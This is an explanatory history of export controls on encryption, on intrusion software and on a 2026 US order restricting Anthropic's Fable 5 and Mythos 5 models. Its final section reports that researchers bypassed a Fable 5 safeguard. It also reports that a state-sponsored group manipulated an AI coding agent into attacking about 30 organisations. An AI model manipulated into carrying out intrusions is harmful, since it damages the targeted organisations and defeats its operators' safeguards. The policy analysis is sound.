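The 1999 total of 805 products overstates what a target could have used instead of a strong American product. Only 167 of them definitely had a cipher stronger than DES, which a purpose-built machine had broken in 56 hours the year before. Those 167 were still plenty for a buyer who knew what to look for. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, but readers can check the count against the long appendix of named products.

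Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable with American ones on average, with good and bad products in both groups, but they did not publish test results. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which they summarise, reported that some foreign products were less secure than their labels indicated and that customers had no way to tell. It also found that every major producing country restricted encryption exports to some extent. Check Point, an Israeli company with 23% of the world firewall market in 1997, sold strong ciphers alongside its own 48-bit cipher, which it could export more easily.

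Some foreign companies built their business on the American export limits. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than export browsers offered and had half the European internet banking market by 1998. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that passed a weak browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. Banks with enough money could therefore buy strong encryption despite the controls, as could any criminal group that wanted to.

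Few people used foreign encryption products. According to the 1996 study, American software still dominated world markets, and Schneier and colleagues wrote twenty years later that the most widely used products were American. They argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a weakened American product could easily switch, and that criminals too careless to switch would make other mistakes. This is a good argument about determined targets, but police and spy agencies also gain when careless targets keep using weakened products.

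### What criminals used

In 1997 Dorothy Denning, who had defended the Clipper chip, and William Baugh, a vice-president of a defence contractor, collected cases in which police had encountered encryption. They sent a questionnaire to lists of computer-crime investigators and intelligence specialists, and talked to officers in several countries. They found only cases that people remembered and chose to report, so their collection cannot show how often police encountered encryption. They also left out classified intelligence work.

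Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reported that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations. Police got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed a password or used other evidence. Japanese police read the files of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, after finding the key on a floppy disk. Encryption did stop a few cases, including two thefts of intellectual property. *Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997) describes a Maryland case in which officers could not open the files of a drug dealer they suspected of forging documents, and he was convicted only on the drug charges. Denning told Garfinkel that she no longer had a position on what the government should do.

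The FBI's forensic unit estimated that 5 to 6% of its 2,000 computer cases in 1996 involved encryption. Denning and Baugh used this figure to estimate that 500 to 1,000 cases a year worldwide involved encryption, with the number growing by 50 to 100% a year. The FBI's director counted 5 wiretaps frustrated by encryption in 1995 and 12 in 1996, when American courts approved about 1,150 wiretaps.

The criminals who encrypted had little trouble getting good software. Most of the paedophiles and hackers in the study's cases could install PGP. The Italian mafia had reportedly downloaded it, and Dutch gangs had hired hackers who used it. Most large criminal groups did not bother. A password-recovery company told Denning and Baugh that it could open 80 to 85% of files protected by ordinary commercial software, and that in 90% of cases it got in through a part of the system other than the cipher.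 Much of the weakness that helped the police therefore came from bad design, which export rules did not require.

Denning and Baugh expected trouble when strong encryption came preinstalled, because many criminals would use whatever was on their computers. Later wiretap counts support this prediction. Since 2000, Congress has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to count wiretaps that encounter encryption. The 2015 figures in the table below come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), the 2020 figures from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*, and the latest from the courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

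| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 22 | 0 |
| 2002 | 34, including 18 from earlier years | 0 |
| 2012 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

From 2001 to 2014, encryption defeated 15 of 32,539 wiretap orders, according to the Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre in Virginia. In 2025 it defeated 486 of 1,735. The biggest change between those periods was that phone makers and messaging services turned on strong encryption for everyone. WhatsApp finished turning it on for its roughly one billion users in April 2016.

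Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, argued in 2015 that agents would not pursue a wiretap if they expected the suspect to use encryption, as The Intercept reported in *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The counts must therefore miss some cases in which encryption would have defeated a wiretap, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Agents would have had to predict encryption correctly almost every time until 2015 and then lose that ability.

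The counts also cover only American wiretaps, and the export rules never stopped an American criminal from using strong encryption at home, so the counts cannot measure what the rules denied foreign targets. They do show that free software with strong encryption hardly affected the police for twenty years, until companies made such encryption the default.

### The best case for the controls

Supporters of the controls can argue that they helped agencies sort traffic in bulk. The rules did little to stop anyone who went looking for PGP, but they strongly affected mass-market software, which determined what everyone else used. The 1996 government study acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving security in general-purpose software, and the National Research Council's committee also thought they had slowed the spread of encryption.

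The rules probably caused only part of the delay in adopting encryption, since most web traffic stayed unencrypted long after the US government lifted most of the limits. But they may have added some years to it, particularly for email programs and office software that might otherwise have included strong encryption from the start.

The Swiss company Crypto AG offers the best evidence of how useful weak encryption abroad was to intelligence agencies. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020, using a classified CIA history, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The NSA helped design machines whose output it could decrypt. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold the company's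 assets in 2018.

According to the CIA history, about 40% of the foreign-government messages that the NSA decrypted at times in the 1980s came from Crypto AG machines. American analysts could read 80 to 90% of the Iranian messages they intercepted during Iran's war with Iraq. Even a hostile government with a reason to look for better encryption did not always do so. Iran grew suspicious in 1992 and held one of the company's salesmen for nine months, but resumed buying its machines soon after his release.

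This weakens the argument from foreign availability. Switzerland ranked fifth among foreign producers in the 1999 survey, and a count of products could not show which ones an intelligence agency had rigged. Buyers could inspect PGP's published source code, but the governments that bought sealed machines had to trust the seller.

Crypto AG is weaker evidence for export limits themselves. The agencies gained access by secretly controlling a supplier, whereas public limits on American software would have prompted customers to look elsewhere. The closest parallel to export control was in the 1950s, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries got weaker ones. The Soviet Union and China, the main targets of American intelligence, never bought from the company.

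James Lewis, an export-control specialist writing for the think tank CEPA, disagrees with the controls' supporters. He lists encryption among several technologies in which American limits lost the country markets "without affecting opponent capabilities", and says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the limits ended. Brokat's success fits this account, but the 1996 study found that American software was still dominant. Lewis gives no evidence about what the opponents used. His claim that their capabilities were unaffected is plausible for Russia and China, which had their own cipher designers, but too strong if applied to every target. He also allows that export controls in general can make an opponent's products more expensive and less capable.

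### Who was denied what

| Intended target | What the export rules probably denied | For how long | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers with their own cipher designers, such as Russia and China | Almost nothing for state secrets | No significant period | High |
| Smaller governments | Some American products, though foreign suppliers were available | Decades, in the case of hardware | Low, because the benefit from Crypto AG had a different cause |
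| Criminals and terrorists who sought out encryption | Strong free software, briefly if at all | Until September 1992 at the latest | High |
| Criminals who used whatever came installed | Strong encryption by default in American software | A few years at most, between 1992 and 2000 | Low |
| Ordinary foreign users whose traffic agencies collected in bulk | The same | The same, and longer where weak settings survived | Low |

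Confidence is high where a public event settles the question, as with PGP 2.0, which was on the internet in September 1992 and required no American licence for anyone who wanted it. Confidence is low for the last two groups because the estimate depends on how soon companies would have built strong encryption into ordinary products without the rules. They were slow to do so after 2000, which suggests they would not have hurried.

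A few years' delay could still have been very valuable, because one decrypted message can matter more than a million unread ones. The National Research Council's committee wanted the United States to relax the controls gradually and keep some of them, which suggests that the benefit was real in 1996 but shrinking, and no longer justified the existing limits.

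## The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 about forty governments agreed to require licenses for exports of spyware, which, unlike encryption, is a tool for attackers. But their wording also covered work that defenders do every day to find and repair software flaws.

### What the governments agreed

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that has agreed since 1996 on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union. China and Israel did not belong, though Israeli law adopts the lists automatically. Members cannot veto each other's sales, as members of the group's Cold War predecessor could. As Ruohonen and Kimppa explain in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself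 which sales to allow.

The 2011 uprisings in the Arab world revealed that governments there were spying on dissidents with Western products. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that human-rights groups sued a French company over equipment it supplied to Libya, and that Privacy International pressed Britain to restrict spyware sales. Britain and France then persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add two kinds of product to its control lists.

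One of the 2013 controls covered equipment for monitoring a country's main internet traffic. A system needed a licence only if it performed every function on a list, which included searching traffic for a named person and mapping that person's contacts. Few defenders need such a system, and this control drew few complaints.

The other control concerned "intrusion software", defined as software that evades security monitoring or defeats "protective countermeasures", and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export rules, told Congress that the control was aimed at three European vendors (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016). Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma, which sold FinFisher in Germany, made spyware for police and intelligence agencies. VUPEN in France sold exploits, code that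 takes advantage of software flaws.

The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone with an infected phone might export it by accident.

### How the wording reached a bug report

Suppose a program sets aside room for a file name of 100 characters but never checks the length. A researcher in Switzerland finds that a longer name spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites the address of the program's next instruction. An attacker could then make the program run code hidden in the name. Operating systems shuffle memory addresses to prevent this, so she writes an exploit that gets around the shuffling, which proves to the program's maker that the flaw is serious.

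A researcher who finds a flaw in a program may send its maker an exploit that defeats a protective countermeasure and makes the program run instructions supplied from outside. That exploit is intrusion software, but sending it alone might not require a licence. The maker's engineers also need to know how it works, and her explanation could require a licence because it is knowledge for developing intrusion software.

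According to *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (2016), by Microsoft's lawyer for cybersecurity, if such a report arrived from Switzerland, an American employee would probably need a licence to discuss the details with the researcher. The application would take 6 to 10 hours to prepare and about 30 days to approve. Microsoft might then need more licences to involve its own developers, because US rules treat giving controlled knowledge to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States.

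Goodwin said that Microsoft handled more than 1,000 such reports a year. If each needed one licence, the applications would take 6,000 to 10,000 hours, or a year's work for about three to five full-time employees. Microsoft could afford to employ them, but the month's delay was more serious because criminals might already be using a reported flaw.

The rules also exempted published information, as the encryption rules had exempted printed books. A researcher could therefore post the full details of a flaw online, where criminals could read them, without a licence, but might need one to send them privately to the only company that could fix it.

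### The American rule, 2015 to 2021

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually puts Wassenaar changes straight into force. This time its officials worried about the effect on security research and asked for comments first. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published on 20 May 2015, made the control broader in practice than most other countries had. Under it, the control covered "proprietary research" on software flaws and penetration testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. It also removed nearly all the usual licensing exceptions.

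By January 2016 the Bureau had received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some commenters objected that the definition also covered tools for removing malware and patching programs, because these change how other software runs. Others argued that security companies use the same techniques as intruders to test clients' networks, but with permission. Many feared the rule would hinder research, since the people who find flaws are often self-taught outsiders with no contract with the company they report them to. Some praised the aim and proposed exceptions. The comments came mostly from the industry that would have had to apply for licences, but officials accepted much of the criticism. Speaking for the State Department, Van Diepen (2016) admitted in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen* that the first version had "missed the mark".

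The government consulted industry poorly before agreeing to the control. Commerce showed an early proposal to its advisory committees, which raised no objection. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec told the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2016 that, as far as she knew, no cybersecurity company sat on those committees at the time. She also said that Wassenaar had adopted different wording from the text the committees saw.

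The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in July 2015. On 29 February 2016 the administration decided to renegotiate the control itself, according to *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls* (Langevin, 2016). The other Wassenaar members refused to narrow it that December but agreed a year later. They exempted knowledge that people exchange to report flaws or respond to break-ins, and software that only installs basic updates. They also narrowed the reference to software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, using the phrase "command and control" instead. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on the American team, later compared the 2013 wording with a June 2026 order on two AI models in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

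The United States finally adopted the control in a rule published on 21 October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled products to most countries without applying for a licence.

| | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to ordinary companies | Licence for every country except Canada | No licence for most countries |
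| Explaining a flaw to a foreign software maker | Licence, unless the details were public | Exempt |
| Sales to foreign governments | Licence, with favourable review for Australia, Britain and New Zealand | Licence for governments on US lists of concern, with some exceptions |
| Products likely to be misused | Presumed refusal if they used flaws unknown to the software's maker or hid themselves deep in a system | Licence if the seller has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission |

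The 2021 rule depends much more on the buyer and the buyer's purpose than on what the software does. That suits tools that both attackers and defenders use, but sellers have to find out more about their customers. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), thought the exception depended so much on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. The Bureau expected the whole rule to have little effect on industry.

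### What defenders lost

Companies were mostly describing harm they expected from a 2015 proposal that never took effect. Symantec, which needed fewer than a dozen export licences, expected to need at least 1,000 under the proposal. McGuire put the average time to develop an application at six months, while Goodwin expected to spend 6 to 10 hours preparing one. The companies may have been counting different things, but the gap is a reason to treat both estimates with caution.

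The control did take effect elsewhere, and there are a few reports of actual losses. In 2015 the computer company HP withdrew from sponsoring Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate new flaws and the sponsor passes them to the makers. HP told Threatpost that it could not get licences in time. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the contest, said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, a figure the company would not confirm. The contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016, before Wassenaar changed its wording, and awarded $215,000 in prizes, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). So the licensing problem could be overcome, but the legal uncertainty cost money and may have delayed the reporting of some flaws to the makers.

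The British student Grant Willcox left several exploits out of his dissertation on Microsoft's security software. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that he blamed both Wassenaar and his university's ethics board, so the control may not have been the only cause. Threatpost called his work one of the few publicly reported casualties. McGuire told the House hearing that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers studied the local rules.

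Van Diepen argued that most members, 31 by his department's count, had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware replied that those countries had few security companies to harm. But his own evidence partly contradicts this. More than half of the flaws reported to VMware in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries, and several came from small European research firms, although the EU had adopted the control by then. Perhaps these researchers ignored the rule, did not know about it or did not need individual licences. The EU already had a general licence for sending most dual-use goods to the United States and a few other allies, while the American proposal would have required an application for nearly every country.

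The 2013 controls on intrusion software seem to have harmed defenders much less than the export limits on encryption did, largely because the United States asked for comments before applying them and then dropped its version. The comparison is uncertain because nobody can count the researchers who found a flaw and decided not to report it.

### The case for licensing spyware

Almost all campaigners had opposed limits on encryption, but they split over spyware. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sided with the security companies, while other human-rights groups had pushed for the 2013 control. Those groups reasoned that a government that must approve each sale can block sales to regimes that torture dissidents, and that without licensing, companies could make such sales legally and in secret. Many of these groups also opposed the American version as too broad.

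Opponents replied that software is too easy to copy to control. Mulholland held up the code for exploiting Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in encryption software, and pointed out that it was 40 lines long and he could photocopy it. Van Diepen answered that governments already control the export of dangerous germs, some of which people can dig up in their gardens, and believe the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

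Mulholland's point holds for a single exploit but is weaker for spyware vendors. Anyone with a copy of PGP could use it for years without contacting its author, but spyware stops working when the phone's maker repairs the flaw it relies on. Customers therefore need a steady supply of new exploits, and they also need training and technical support. A government can interrupt that supply and support more easily than it can retrieve software that has already been distributed.

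### What happened to the vendors

Ruiu told Threatpost that the control "doesn't do diddly to the bad guys", but VUPEN's response suggests that it had a small effect. Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* reports that the firm, which also supplied the NSA, promised to sell only to approved agencies in approved countries, though outsiders could not check this. In 2015 VUPEN's founder started a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, which had not adopted the control.

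Italy's treatment of Hacking Team shows how much depends on the government that issues the licences. In late 2014, the Italian economic ministry, worried about human rights, used a general legal power to make the company apply for approval of every export. Hacking Team warned officials that this could destroy the company. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the ministry granted it a global licence in April 2015, three months after the EU's spyware rules took effect. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries the licence covered, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia. The company was freer to sell under the new international control than under Italy's own emergency measure.

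Three months later a hacker published the company's emails, which revealed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. Sudan had bought the software in 2012, before any control existed, though Goodwin cited the sales to both countries as a failure of the control. Italy revoked the global licence in March 2016. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU and expected approval for some sales outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*. The leak probably hurt the company more than the lost licence did. A new owner took over Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found Memento's spyware on computers in Russia.

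FinFisher's end is better evidence for licensing, because the licence requirement gave German prosecutors an offence to investigate. Activists and journalists complained to them in 2019 that the company's spyware had appeared in Turkey without a German export licence. The company went bankrupt in February 2022, according to the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. In 2023, prosecutors charged four former managers with breaking export law.

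Export licensing did little to stop the Israeli company NSO Group from selling its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and opposition politicians. Pegasus takes over a phone and reads messages that encryption protected in transit. NSO needed approval from Israel's defence ministry for its exports, and the ministry approved these sales. The licensing system was working as Israel intended, and Israel valued the diplomatic benefits of the sales.

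### Measures against named companies

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List, which stops listed companies from buying American technology without a licence. Unlike the usual controls, this restricted what the vendors could buy rather than what they could sell. The rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. The Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the number of countries eligible to buy its companies' hacking tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned its attempt to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

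These measures harmed defenders very little, since a researcher reporting a flaw has no reason to deal with NSO. They also did more visible damage to NSO than eight years of Wassenaar controls had, but they did not put it out of business. In October 2025 a group of American investors bought control of the company. The same month, a federal judge banned it from attacking users of WhatsApp, which had sued over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of them.

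Other vendors have been harder to restrict. Commerce listed Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware, in July 2023, and the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on it and its founder in March 2024. In December 2025 Google reported that Intellexa was still supplying customers with exploits for newly discovered flaws. A listing does the most harm to a company that wants American investors, suppliers or buyers, as NSO did, and much less to one that can manage without them or trade under another name.

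## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Entity List restricted what foreign spyware companies could buy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to an American company, the AI developer Anthropic, and required a licence for any foreigner to use its two newest models. Both were hosted models that could find flaws in software. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

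### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company kept it from the public but, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations that build or run important software so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

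The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to report more slowly. But most maintainers had had only a few weeks to make repairs, and the usual deadline before a flaw is published is 90 days.

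Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rightly complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he cited no tests. Anthropic could point to a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

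### From release to shutdown

On 2 June the White House also issued an executive order on advanced AI. It asked agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement.

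| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warns senior officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign user, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 June | Security professionals publish a letter asking the government to lift the order |
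| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict ones, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, so that vetted defenders could use its full abilities. Jassy's warning came after Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards.

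Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that it required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide" and for access by any "foreign person", wherever they were. That term covers everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the order also barred some of Anthropic's staff. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

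On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the whole order.

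### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second, a regulation, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China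 and Russia. This regulation is a poor fit for the order, which covered users in every country, including close allies.

The larger difficulty is what counts as an "export". Exporting can mean sending an item abroad or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the technology, but someone who uses a served model gets only its answers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

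Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one answer the department might give, that remote access gives away the technology through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules on releases inside the United States do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

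Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer helping someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers. A control on the weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

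The legal case against the order was therefore strong, but Anthropic did not take it to court. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company complied while it negotiated.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave three reasons for the order, and one of them rests on Anthropic's own statements. On 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic says it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and that its teams and outside testers, including the US government, together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Even so, an official who had read the 2 June statement had reason to worry when a major customer and investor got past one of the safeguards within two days.

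Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly, and he denied any link to the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. According to Nolan, officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation before the order. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust. Amodei maintained that the bypass was narrow and did not justify a recall. Both sides agree that he declined to withdraw the model, but they disagree about how serious the problem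 was.

The third reason was China. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Nobody has explained why officials suspected this or which group they meant. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the matter and that the company does not allow use of its products from China.

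That ban had failed before. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. So the fear was reasonable, even though there is little evidence for the specific report about Mythos.

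Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, makes such assessments. Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for release. If both reports are accurate, Lutnick acted either against the judgement of the government's testers or on information they did not have.

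The best argument for acting early, whatever the details of the bypass, is that a government cannot take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. Hoefer (2026) makes this argument in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. He thinks critics are too dismissive of controlling a model simply because it has a dangerous ability, whether or not it adds to what an adversary can already do. The argument is weaker for a served model than for published weights, since the provider can end access. But attackers would keep any working exploits they had obtained and any answers they had saved for distillation.

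### The security professionals' objections

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute and said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The test covered only the results in Amazon's report, so it could not show what a more persistent attacker would have got from Fable 5.

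Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, and nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it. SC Media reports that the signers considered models like Mythos "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They accepted that government could regulate AI, but wanted it to use scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to impose only the smallest restrictions that would keep the public safe. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

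Zack Korman, the co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other, and he had a point. If other models could do the same work, attackers and defenders could both switch to them and lose little from the order. The signers could avoid the contradiction by arguing that Fable 5 was much better at ordinary programming and only slightly better at finding flaws, but then they would have to claim a smaller loss to defence.

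Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had helped to renegotiate the 2013 controls on intrusion software, made a narrower and stronger argument. Anthropic had chosen her to review Amazon's report privately, although she also sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. In her view, it showed the work that defenders do every day: finding a flaw, repairing it and checking the repair. She argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign and open-weight models would soon match it anyway. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the administration responded by portraying her as a "radical Democrat", which did not answer her technical argument.

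Stamos distinguished Fable 5 from the Mythos models. Code that demonstrates a flaw can help an intruder, but it also helps a security team understand what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn such code into a complete attack without human help, and only vetted organisations had access to them. By this account, the order took an ordinary defensive tool from the public and an exceptional one from defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

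### What defenders lost in eighteen days

Defenders lost less than the letter implied, mainly because the shutdown was short and came early. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few security teams could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that customers kept all the company's other models. Business customers had already used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the three weeks before 22 May. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, but they apparently kept Mythos Preview, the model that had produced their results so far.

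The loss also mattered less because repairs were slow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported, and the models had flagged 37,966 in all. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings.

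These counts allow a rough upper estimate of the harm to open-source software. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between May and November, a little over three a day. Stopping this work completely for 18 days would have delayed about 58 patches. The order almost certainly delayed fewer, because reviewers and maintainers still had thousands of findings to work through. The estimate leaves out the partners' private software, for which nobody has published daily figures.

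The count of published flaws shows no interruption either. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by 21 major organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview was about 490. But an organisation may publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it, so a pause in discovery in June could be hidden in later figures.

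Foreign defenders probably fared worse than American ones. The 26 June exemption went to US organisations, although Glasswing had recently admitted members in more than 15 countries. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it was shut off. CEPA concluded that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans.

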